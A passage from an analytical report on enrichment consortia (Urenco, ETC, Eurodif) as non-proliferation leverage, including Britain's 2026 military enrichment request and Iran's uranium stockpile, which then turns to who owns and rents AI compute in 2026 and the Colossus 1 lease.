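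The Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco now owns jointly with the French company Orano, designs, makes and installs the centrifuges. The staff who run the plant feed uranium gas in and take the product out, but in principle have no access to the technology inside the centrifuges. Hibbs and Rengifo call such plants "black boxes", with a few grey areas. A few people at the American nuclear regulator and at Urenco's subsidiary have received some design information under formal agreements, because the regulator needed to know that the plant was safe.

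A host government could still seize such a plant and run the machines already in it, but replacing them or building more would be much harder. In the model at the start, the arrangement has little effect on M, the cost of misusing the shared plant, but it keeps P high because the host learns little about building another plant by hosting this one.

The United States had its own centrifuge designs, so the closed technology mattered less to it than the promise of peaceful use. American warheads contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen with a half-life of about twelve years, and the government replenishes it by irradiating special rods in civilian power reactors. American policy treats this as military production, so the reactors must burn "unobligated" uranium, meaning uranium that no agreement reserves for peaceful use. Urenco's uranium does not qualify, even when it is enriched in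 New Mexico.

Urenco's owners were less strict than their customer. They argued that the fuel mainly produced electricity and that tritium was a by-product, according to Bannink, who draws on a 2014 report by the US Government Accountability Office. The Joint Committee agreed to supply uranium knowing that the reactors might make tritium, and news of a contract with the utility that runs them emerged in 2017. The three governments also said that their agreement with the United States did not prevent Urenco from supplying fuel enriched to up to 20 per cent for military reactors.

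The US government did not accept that reading and began to pay for plants free of any foreign condition. In 2019 it gave Centrus $115 million for a test plant using American centrifuges. After a study that began in 2024, it awarded BWXT a contract to build a pilot plant, as a step towards producing highly enriched uranium for military purposes again. The peaceful-use condition therefore kept Urenco's uranium out of American military programmes, but largely because the US government itself read the condition strictly. It could do so because it had large stocks of old material to use in the meantime.

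### France joins the centrifuge makers

ETC took over Urenco's centrifuge development and manufacture in 2003. In July 2005, France and the three Urenco governments signed the Treaty of Cardiff, which allowed the French company Areva, now Orano, to buy half of ETC. France's only enrichment plant now uses ETC's centrifuges. Urenco and Orano buy their centrifuges from ETC but compete to sell enrichment, and European competition officials insisted that neither owner share commercial data with ETC's managers.

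A Quadripartite Committee of the four governments protects the classified designs. The Dutch parliament debated the treaty much longer than the German and British parliaments did because it wanted to be sure the new company would not spread the technology further.

The Cardiff treaty also restricts its members unequally. Members without nuclear weapons may use the technology only for peaceful purposes, and France may not use plants on its territory to make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials found no corresponding limit on Britain.

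The treaty did create something that the four governments can withhold. All of Western Europe's large enrichment plants now depend on one centrifuge maker, ETC, which makes it a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can shut others out. The glut in enrichment then shrank the capacity to make centrifuges. Prices were too low to justify new plants, so ETC announced in 2012 that it would cut about 1,400 of its 2,000 jobs.

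### What Britain asked for

Britain made highly enriched uranium for its weapons at Capenhurst until 1962, in a diffusion plant that no longer exists. After that it obtained all its military supplies of the material from the United States under a 1958 defence agreement, which the two countries last amended in 2024. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for any purpose in 1992 and has no plant that can do so. It fuels its own submarines from old stocks. The International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks doubts about future American supply explain the British plan. If so, Britain is in much the same position as the foreign utilities that the United States turned away in 1974.

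In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence announced in *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024) that Britain was exploring ways to re-establish a fuel cycle for defence reactors. The ministry promised to respect the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Britain's voluntary 1995 moratorium on producing material for nuclear weapons. On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the government had formally asked for its help. In August the company confirmed to Wyputta that the request concerned the Capenhurst site (*Deutscher Urananreicherer*, 2026).

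Urenco is also building a civil plant at Capenhurst, which some critics have linked to the navy's needs. The UK Government's *Statement on civil nuclear fuel use* describes a £196 million grant to Urenco for fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent, for new types of power reactor, with supplies from 2031. This project is separate from the military request, and its fuel would not be enriched enough for British submarine reactors, which use weapons-grade uranium.

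The navy's needs would take up little enrichment capacity. In 1959 the old diffusion plant could produce 1,600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. Centrifuges would need about 323,000 SWU to match that, at 202 SWU per kilogram enriched to 93 per cent. This is 7 per cent of the capacity Bannink gives for Urenco's existing plant at Capenhurst. At the spot price Urenco reports for June 2026, about $200 per SWU, the work would cost about $65 million. Britain could easily afford that, but no commercial supplier sells enrichment to this level.

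### Why the treaties leave room for a separate plant

Britain could in theory make the fuel in Urenco's existing plant, because Article VI(2) bars the joint plants from making weapons-grade uranium for explosives, but not for submarine reactors. The International Panel on Fissile Materials doubts that the other owners would accept this, because they founded Urenco to develop the commercial uses of the centrifuge.

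A separate plant would avoid each restriction. It would sell nothing, so the ban on commercial activity outside the partnership would not apply. It would not be a joint enterprise, so neither the ban on weapons-grade production nor the safeguards clause would cover it. The remaining limit on military use would not bind Britain, because it applies only to members without nuclear weapons.

The request has a precedent in A3, a centrifuge plant that the Royal Navy ordered for submarine fuel and that opened alongside Urenco's at Capenhurst in 1984. When the plan caused some concern in the Netherlands in 1982, the Labour politician Relus ter Beek replied that each country owned the centrifuge technique and could therefore use it for its own military purposes. Bannink reports that A3 never made highly enriched uranium. It enriched uranium to somewhat more than 5 per cent for shipment to the United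 States, which either enriched it further or exchanged it for highly enriched material for British military use. The Ministry of Defence cancelled the contract in 1991.

But a new plant needs centrifuges, and Britain now has to get them from ETC, which is half owned by the French. It did not depend on such a company in 1984. The governments' two committees have no explicit power to refuse a member centrifuges or attach conditions to them, but the Cardiff treaty's guarantee of supply does not cover a military plant. The decision therefore falls to ETC's shareholders. The International Panel on Fissile Materials argues that the Netherlands, Germany or France could each tell its representatives to vote against the delivery.

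France would have the strongest position, since Orano's half of the shares should be enough to deadlock a vote. The Dutch and the Germans would have to act through Urenco's half, in which each country's shareholders hold a third. Any such decision would formally be an internal company matter, so parliaments and the public might learn little about it.

A refusal would probably delay Britain rather than stop it. ETC has a site at Capenhurst, and Britain developed its own centrifuges before Urenco existed, so building its own enrichment capacity would not take the decades a newcomer would need. Britain could also wait for the United States to resume production. Both alternatives would be slow, and a government that must keep submarines at sea would presumably concede a good deal to avoid them, which gives the partners some leverage.

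### How the partners have responded

The Dutch government responded on the day of the announcement with a letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Berendsen, 2026). Berendsen, the foreign minister, wrote that Britain had reserved the right to use Urenco's technology for national defence when the partners founded the company, and that Urenco was therefore obliged to cooperate. Berendsen also wrote that Urenco's involvement was compatible with international law and that the British plan contributed to the collective security of the Netherlands and its allies. According to an accompanying memo, the government could not make further details public. It gave no sign that it would ask parliament for approval.

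If the minister is right that Urenco must cooperate, the partners' votes give them much less control than they appear to. The International Panel on Fissile Materials could not establish whether anyone wrote down the British reservation in 1970, although the treaty leaves the possibility open. Ter Beek's 1982 remark suggests that Dutch politicians already understood the arrangement this way. But even if Urenco must help, ETC, which is half owned by a French company, may not be obliged to deliver centrifuges. The minister also appealed to collective security, which suggests that the government would have agreed even without a legal obligation.

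In 2013, one European enrichment expert told Hibbs and Rengifo that "the Netherlands would say no" if any shareholder tried to sway the committees in its own favour on a matter of security or proliferation. The Dutch had asked for stricter terms for Brazil and for future shareholders. But they approved an exception for Britain, an ally with nuclear weapons, within a day of the announcement.

France is unlikely to object, since its own plant uses ETC's centrifuges and supplies low-enriched uranium for French naval reactors. But the British case is more sensitive. Neither France nor Russia is believed to use weapons-grade uranium in its naval reactors, whereas a British plant would make material that could be used directly in a warhead, so Britain would need a way to prove that none of it was.

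The German government at first made no public statement. It has a seat on the Joint Committee, but RWE and E.ON own the German shares in Urenco, which may have made it easier for the government to stay silent. In July the opposition Left Party asked the government about the military use of Urenco's uranium, according to *Militärische Interessen* (2026), published by the anti-nuclear campaign site umweltFAIRaendern.

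Berlin's plan to buy the utilities' third of Urenco for about €4 billion emerged from the federal budget negotiations on 12 November. That price would value the whole company at around €12 billion. According to insiders in a press report quoted by umweltFAIRaendern, the utilities want to sell because the stake has had no strategic value for them since Germany closed its reactors, and because Urenco is doing more and more military work at Britain's request.

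The government's motives are less clear. *Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund, 2026) cites a report in the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, based on government sources, that the aim is to secure European control over a company with a central role in Britain's nuclear deterrent. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) suggests that the government also wants the company for military purposes. *Kiesewetter begrüßt geplanten Urenco-Einstieg des Bundes* (2026) reports that Roderich Kiesewetter, a Christian Democrat who specialises in defence, welcomed the plan. In *Atomare Rüstung*, Mona Neubaur, the Green economy minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, whose ministry supervises the Gronau plant, told Wyputta (2026) that the reports had stunned her. She objected to spending so much while supporting Urenco's move from energy towards military use.

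The purchase would give the German federal government a more direct say over the British plant. Germany's veto in the Joint Committee does not cover a separate military facility, and the government does not yet own the shares through which it could influence ETC. If it owned a third of Urenco, it could instruct the German representatives itself. The reasons reported so far suggest that it would be more likely to vote for the delivery than against it.

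## Iran, a shareholder in Eurodif that built its own plants

Urenco's partners pooled a technology that each had already worked on. In Eurodif, a French-led consortium of the same years, France kept the technology to itself, while the other members supplied money and received enriched uranium. Iran joined in 1975 and later built its own enrichment plants. Its shares in Eurodif did little or nothing to stop Iran from doing so.

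### A plant that only France could run

Eurodif began as a study group in 1972 and became a company the next year. Its plant at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion from 1979 to 2012. Each partner helped pay for the plant and could buy enriched uranium in proportion to its shares. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* describes clear non-proliferation advantages in this arrangement. The partners took no part in running the plant, so they had little opportunity to learn the technology or divert material, and France already had nuclear weapons. An IAEA expert group (2005) later treated the "Eurodif model" and Urenco's as the two standard designs for a new joint plant.

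This arrangement reduced the partners' influence. Without technical information, they could hardly judge whether the company should invest in a new process. The plant was governed only by French law, whereas Urenco's governments have a treaty and each holds a veto.

Secrecy also mattered less at Tricastin than at Urenco's plants, because even a partner that learned everything about diffusion could not have hidden a diffusion plant. Tricastin's used about 2,700 megawatts, the output of three reactors, while the centrifuge plant that replaced it needs about 50 megawatts for similar production.

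Iran took over the tenth of Eurodif that Sweden had given up in 1974. Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes the shareholdings from a 1977 survey for the US government. France held 28 per cent, Italy 25, Belgium and Spain 11 each, and a holding company called Sofidif the remaining 25. France owned 60 per cent of Sofidif and Iran 40, which gave Iran its 10 per cent of Eurodif. France controlled Sofidif, and with it 53 per cent of Eurodif, so Iran was a minority owner of both. Iran also took 20 per cent of Coredif, a second consortium set up to study building another plant of the same type.

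Arms Control Today puts Eurodif's output at 8 million SWU a year. Iran's entitlement to a tenth of that was enough to fuel five large reactors, and in the late 1970s it had four on order, two from West Germany and two from France.

### The loan and the settlement

Iran's main contribution was a loan. France and Iran signed a general cooperation agreement in 1974. According to the French Court of Cassation's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), Iran agreed in February 1975 to lend France's Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion, guaranteed by the French state. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment.

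After the revolution Iran stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it needed and suspended its payments. In June 1979 the new government announced that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would take no enriched uranium. Eurodif and Sofidif went to arbitration. To secure their claims, they persuaded a Paris court to freeze a provisional nine billion francs of the money France owed Iran. An appeal court lifted the freeze in 1982, but a second appeal court restored it, and in 1989 the Court of Cassation rejected Iran's final challenge.

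The investment had therefore given France leverage over Iran, because France could keep Iran's money while the two sides argued about what Iran owed. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) relayed an Iranian report that France had repaid $330 million that November, with other claims still open. MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991) reported that arbitrators had ordered Iran in October 1991 to pay 4.06 billion francs, about $716 million, for a cancelled nuclear power station. That award was separate from the Eurodif claim.

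France and Iran settled at the end of 1991. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and the French firms received compensation, partly from an export insurer. American prices had risen to about two and a half times their 1975 level, so Iran almost certainly lost money in real terms.

By then Iran wanted the uranium after all. France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) later explained that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Iran kept its shares but had lost the right that made them useful, and Eurodif never delivered any fuel to it.

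### What the shares restrained

Iranian officials have used this episode to argue that foreign supply is unreliable and that Iran must therefore enrich uranium itself. The history only partly supports them. Iran itself cancelled the contract in 1979. It also told IAEA inspectors in 2003 that it had decided on a centrifuge programme in 1985 and had obtained drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987. Both dates come before the French refusal, so the refusal cannot have started the programme. The frozen loan may have contributed, as may the German builder's refusal to return and finish the reactors at Bushehr. At the least, Eurodif gave Iran a good argument for continuing the programme.

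In the model at the start, a member's loss from expulsion, L, depends on what it receives from the consortium. Iran received no fuel, so after 1991 France could withhold only a dividend. France withheld it in 2007, after a UN resolution had frozen the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation. A journalist questioning the ministry mentioned dividends of €17–18 million for 2006. Losing that amount was not going to make Iran's government give up centrifuges after two decades of work on them.

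The restriction on technology, however, seems to have held. In Reuters' *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant* (2009), a spokeswoman for Areva, the French company that then ran Eurodif, called Iran a "sleeping partner" and said there had been no transfer of technology. Iran's centrifuges came through A. Q. Khan's network. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology back to the Netherlands, and so to a consortium that Iran had never joined. Keeping Eurodif's technology secret did not make it harder for Iran to build its own plants, because Khan's network was selling a technology better suited to that purpose.

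Belgium, Italy and Spain never built enrichment plants, but it is hard to credit their shares in Eurodif for that. They had little commercial reason to build any, especially in the glut that followed.

Tricastin's diffusion plant stopped production in May 2012, according to ASNR, the French nuclear regulator. Orano's *Annual Activity Report 2025* still lists Sofidif as 60 per cent owned by Orano. Sofidif's full name describes a Franco-Iranian company for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion.

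### Whether Iran needed a supplier at all

If Iran could have developed centrifuges without Khan, even perfect secrecy at Urenco would not have stopped it. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT who once advised the US State Department, concludes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. That machine has stayed the same while ordinary engineering has improved. Kemp bases his conclusion on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources", and that access to technology had stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s.

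Kemp infers that policy should pay more attention to why governments want weapons. According to MIT News's summary of the study, today's non-proliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. In the terms used here, he thinks P has been low for decades and most states refrain because G, their gain from a weapon, is small or negative.

Actual programmes have often been slow, even with help. Iran bought drawings and parts, yet took about 21 years to get from its decision in 1985 to its first reactor-grade uranium in April 2006. Libya never built a working plant from its ready-made centrifuges. Iraq hired German engineers in the late 1980s but still had no working plant when the 1991 Gulf War ended its programme.

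Export controls probably caused some of Iran's delay. The rotor of its first centrifuge, the IR-1, consists of aluminium tubes joined by flexible sections of maraging steel, a very strong, export-controlled alloy, and some of Iran's better models also need high-quality carbon fibre. Shortages of these materials helped keep Iran dependent on the IR-1, which broke often, long after Iranian engineers had designed better models.

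Kemp can fairly reply that the basic machine he has in mind is simpler and does not need those materials. Iran's trouble therefore shows that controls hamper a state that copies a demanding design, but not that they would hamper one that started with the simple design. Yet Iran, Libya and Pakistan all preferred to buy or copy. Either they misjudged their own abilities, or developing even a simple centrifuge is harder for a real organisation than the technical requirements suggest. If the second is true, P is higher than Kemp thinks, at least for states with weak engineering institutions.

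Sabotage did clear but temporary damage. The Stuxnet computer worm, usually attributed to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, run at destructive speeds. Iran replaced about 1,000 of them around the end of 2009. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from roughly 4,900 in mid-2009 to 3,800 in early 2010, yet output of enriched uranium kept rising. An explosion cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, but it does not seem to have restrained Iran, which announced within days that it would enrich to 60 per cent, three times its previous highest level.

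Sanctions also did not stop the expansion, even at their tightest, and Iran had around 19,000 centrifuges installed by late 2013. The large reduction came from the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which Iran kept about 6,000 and enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Sanctions were useful here as something to trade away, which is closer to Kemp's emphasis on motives than to the idea of denying a programme parts.

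Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that American specialists have disagreed since 1945 over whether to restrict supply or influence demand. The Iranian evidence suggests that denying supply delayed Iran by years, perhaps a decade or more. Such a delay is valuable if a government may change its mind in the meantime, as Libya's did in 2003, but it is much too short for a consortium that wants to rely on its members having no alternative.

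### The dispute over Iranian soil

The idea of making Iran a partner in a joint plant is older than the current conflict. In 2005 and early 2006, Russia proposed that Iran give up enrichment at home, keep some other parts of the fuel industry, and join a venture that would enrich uranium in Russia. Arms Control Today suggested that Eurodif might explain Iran's reluctance. Russia was offering much the same arrangement that Iran had tried in France, with the plant under another government's control.

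Iran and the United States both revived the idea of joint enrichment in 2025, during talks mediated by Oman. According to press reports that May, Iran suggested a joint venture with Arab neighbours, possibly with American investment. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were the partners most often mentioned. At the end of the month the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, sent Iran a written offer that also included a regional consortium.

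But the two sides disagreed about where the centrifuges would be. According to several newspapers, the American offer would let Iran enrich to a low level for a limited time, until the consortium could supply it from outside the country. President Trump, however, said publicly that the United States would allow no enrichment at all. Iran would accept a consortium only if it could also enrich on its own soil. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American terms on 4 June. Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks.

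There is a reasonable case for a joint plant inside Iran. As at any joint plant, foreign staff would make diversion harder, though the IAEA's expert group added that they must not collude. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, argued in a 2011 article quoted by Pollack that putting all enrichment under multinational control would make national plants like Iran's harder to justify. Iran could also accept a joint plant without appearing to surrender.

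One objection to a joint plant in Iran is that the host could run a secret programme elsewhere. The IAEA's group warned that a joint plant in a country without the technology increases this risk, because the declared plant provides cover. The host can use it to train people and to justify purchases, research and traces of enriched uranium that inspectors might otherwise find suspicious. Iran already has the technology, so training matters less, but the other cover would still be useful. The host could also seize the plant, and a "black box" like Urenco's in New Mexico would do little to hold back a country that makes its own centrifuges.

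Another objection is that a consortium that shared its technology might teach enrichment to Arab states that do not have it. The United Arab Emirates promised the United States in 2009 that it would not enrich. Pollack's example of an earlier leak is Eurochemic, a reprocessing consortium in Belgium that published plant schematics and operating results in its technical reports. North Korea used those reports for its own reprocessing.

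After Eurodif, Iran had reason to fear that if it invested in a plant abroad, another government could again keep the money and withhold the uranium. The American timetable made this worse, since Iran would eventually have closed its own plants and then depended on its partners' goodwill. For Washington, a foreign plant was of little use unless Iran closed its own plants and inspectors could confirm it. But then the closure and inspections would restrain Iran, and the shares would at most be an inducement to accept them.

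In July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment sites, the former foreign minister Mohammad Javad Zarif proposed a broader version, a regional network that would bar its members from nuclear weapons and let them share peaceful nuclear facilities, including enrichment plants. Governments have not built anything based on the proposal.

### After February 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then, negotiations have focused mostly on Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Gulf and European governments complained in June that Iran had no civilian justification for 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent (Massoud, 2026, *Gulf and European states raise concern over Iran's nuclear programme*). The power station at Bushehr was the only site Iran had let the IAEA visit.

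The stock matters because most of the enrichment work has already been done. By the formula given earlier, with tails of 20 per cent, 25 kilograms of weapons uranium would take about 46 kilograms of this material and 69 SWU, compared with 5,050 SWU from natural uranium. A plant with a capacity of 1,000 SWU a year, about a ninetieth of North Korea's, could do this enrichment in under four weeks. The whole stock would be enough for nine bombs. Bombing the enrichment plants raised P, the cost of Iran's own route to a weapon, but by much less than if Iran had held only reactor fuel.

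In June the United States and Iran agreed on a 60-day ceasefire and the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz. American officials said that Iran had also agreed to dilute its uranium, though the two sides still had to discuss how (Gulf News, *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal*, 2026). By September Iran was presenting a new roadmap to end the war, which Sergie described as similar to the June agreement (*Iran presents US with roadmap to end the war*, 2026). In early November Iran sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar, on condition that Washington meet seven demands, according to Arab News (*Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar*, 2026).

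A few days later, Kommersant's *Al Arabiya* (2026) relayed the Arab broadcaster's claim that Washington had made a much larger concession, accepting enrichment in Iran up to the 2015 limit of 3.67 per cent. Iran would have to dilute its 60 per cent uranium, perhaps with a third country's involvement, and the two sides would discuss the return of inspectors. A wider deal might release $6 billion to $9 billion of frozen Iranian assets. The report rests on anonymous sources, and on 21 November Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled over the stockpile. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* also reports his insistence that Iran will not send the uranium abroad.

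The outgoing UN secretary-general has since suggested a compromise that would likewise let Iran enrich to civilian levels. According to Cohen (2026) in *Nuclear Expert*, the Israeli specialist Ephraim Asculai believes that reducing the level of enrichment would not be enough and that any such deal would need proper monitoring.

The terms that Kommersant relayed do not include a jointly owned plant. In 2025 a consortium offered Iran a way to keep enriching while the United States could say that Iran was not enriching alone. If Washington now accepts a national plant with a cap, Iran has little reason to admit partners. The prospective partners may also have less reason to join. Al-Monitor's *US announces civilian nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that in July the United States announced an agreement to establish a civilian nuclear programme in Saudi Arabia. The agreement gives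 the Saudis a route to nuclear power that does not depend on Iran. The consortium could return if the talks fail over enrichment itself, but for now the dispute is about a stockpile that Iran already owns and could finish enriching without help.

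## Who owns and rents out AI compute in 2026

Iran can store its enriched uranium and finish enriching it years later, but compute can't be stored because any hour a chip sits idle is lost. A state that wants to train a large model must therefore own or rent enough chips when it trains the model. Its outside option depends on how many chips exist, who owns them and on what terms the owners rent them out.

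### How many chips there are, and who uses them

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used older chip. The total roughly tripled during 2025. Because installation takes time, only about 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running at the end of the year.

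Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI divides each chipmaker's sales among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts them as the cloud company's.

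These are informed estimates. Much of the best market research is private, and a chip's peak speed is only a rough guide to its speed on a real job.

Several of the companies that train the most advanced models own very few chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading developers were using. The table adds xAI from Epoch AI's earlier article.

| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Where it came from |
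|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly its parent company |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 | not given | Mostly its own |

The OpenAI figure has the firmest basis. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity, which Epoch AI converted into chips using Nvidia's sales mix and the power each server needs. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute, $16.3 billion in 2025, gave 1.64 million chips. The Anthropic figure is based on a memo in which OpenAI, its competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI largely has to guess how each company divides its chips between its AI lab,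 advertising and, at Google, cloud customers.

The middle estimates add up to about 6.2 million H100-equivalents, which is 38 per cent of the world's running compute if 16 million were running and about half if only 12 million were. A longer installation delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, so Epoch AI is probably right that the five used less than half.

Social media companies already use much of the remaining compute to select posts and advertisements, and smaller developers use some of the rest. A newcomer would have to outbid them, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose compute has been growing faster than the world's. In Epoch AI's illustration, if the two together start with a fifth of the world's compute and theirs grows a third faster than the total, they reach about 80 per cent within five years.

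### Neoclouds and national projects

The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of this, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing. The other $47.5 billion came from a group Nvidia calls AI clouds, industrial and enterprise. Sales to this group nearly tripled in a year, raising its share of data-centre revenue from about 31 to 44 per cent.

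Nvidia's figures understate how much compute the hyperscalers buy, however, because Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips make up about three quarters of its stock of compute.

Neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, are the most important owners after the hyperscalers. Epoch AI lists CoreWeave as the largest, with 850 megawatts of active capacity, followed by Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and at least several dozen smaller ones. A state looking for an alternative to a shared cluster therefore has many possible suppliers, but bigger companies already rent some of the capacity. In early 2026 two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 65 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue.

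Neoclouds also depend on borrowed money. Gibson (2026), in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure*, reports an analysis by the research firm GlobalData. Revenue more than doubled at both CoreWeave and Nebius, and Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda during the year. But the companies must build and equip each site long before it earns anything, and their net debt has risen sharply. If lenders cut back, some of the promised capacity may never be built.

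Some of the support comes from Nvidia. According to Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, the company has $102 billion in commitments to lease cloud and data-centre capacity, $32 billion of it directly with neoclouds. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said Nvidia would be "disciplined & selective" in its support.

Neoclouds' financial weakness could raise or lower a consortium's leverage. A neocloud with empty servers and large debts has good reason to accept a customer that a richer company would turn away, which lowers P, the price of outside capacity in the model at the start. But a neocloud that needs Nvidia's backing can hardly ignore any conditions Nvidia attaches.

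Governments outside the United States are also encouraging investment in compute. What Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" made up about 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025, though companies seem to own most of these projects. In August Nvidia (2026) announced partnerships with SK Telecom, NAVER and Brookfield to build AI infrastructure "at gigawatt scale" in South Korea. It also announced a national project in Japan and 35 new supercomputers in development across Europe. One gigawatt of computing equipment with the mix of Nvidia chips OpenAI used in 2025 provides nearly a million H100-equivalents, and newer chips should provide more. If the Korean project reaches one gigawatt, a middle-sized state will have several times the capacity of the largest cluster that changed hands in 2026.

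Epoch AI does not estimate how much compute is in each country, but its ownership figures give a lower limit for the share owned by American companies. The five hyperscalers are all American, and adding xAI's two main sites, with 550,000 H100-equivalents, and at least as much again for CoreWeave brings the American share to about 76 per cent. Companies in China, Europe and the rest of the world therefore owned at most a quarter of the chips counted. The count excludes chips smuggled into China. The share located in the United States could be lower than the share American companies own, because the hyperscalers also build data centres abroad.

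### How Colossus 1 changed hands

The rocket company SpaceX acquired Colossus 1, a cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, when it bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it would rent the whole cluster. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would get more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, drawing over 300 megawatts, within the month. Epoch AI estimates the chips' combined capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

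Anthropic was short of compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80 times in the first quarter, while the company had planned for ten times. SpaceX had compute to spare, and an internal memo put the utilisation of xAI's chips at 11 per cent, according to the Miami Herald (2026). That figure may measure how efficiently the chips ran rather than how many were in use, so 89 per cent of them were not necessarily idle. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 with its other data centres.

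Anthropic's rent was $1.25 billion a month. That is about $5.70 an hour for each of 300,000 H100-equivalents, although the true figure is somewhat lower because the payment also covers part of a second cluster, Colossus 2. In August 2025, an H100 on a three-year lease cost about $1.30 an hour, so Anthropic apparently paid a large premium to get so much compute at once.

The speed of the transfer is the most important difference from enrichment. Building an enrichment plant takes years, and changing suppliers can too. Anthropic took over one of the world's largest clusters from a direct competitor within weeks, without building anything.

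The deal is weaker evidence that a newcomer could rent a cluster for a frontier training run. Oladimeji's *Anthropic to Tap Entire Colossus 1 AI Compute Cluster* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the chips would expand capacity for its paying subscribers, which means running finished models. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes the capacity as for both training and running models. The problems that Bloomberg reported concerned links to other sites, so they do not show that Colossus 1 could not handle a large training run on its own. But Anthropic was an established American company with billions of dollars in revenue. The cluster's owner might refuse a foreign government that wanted to train a forbidden model.

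The programmer Simon Willison noted in June that Anthropic had also booked space in Colossus 2, and that Google was renting from xAI too. By late November, the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026) was reporting that Anthropic would pay $3.1 billion a month from December, once SpaceX had delivered all the agreed capacity. Google was paying $920 million a month under a contract that runs until June 2029.

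Anthropic and SpaceX now have some leverage over each other. Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. After early 2027 the agreement can end on 90 days' notice, and an Anthropic executive told analysts that it would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more. But the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would probably not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips.

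The notice period matters when a tenant wants to train a model its landlord might object to. Colossus 1 could complete a very large training run in about 98 days, as the next calculation shows. A landlord that discovered the run after the first ten days and gave 90 days' notice would be too late to stop it, unless the contract also allowed the landlord to suspend service immediately.

### What a frontier training run takes

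The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs grow by a factor of four to five each year, but it has little data on closed models since early 2025. The calculation below therefore assumes a round 10^27 operations.

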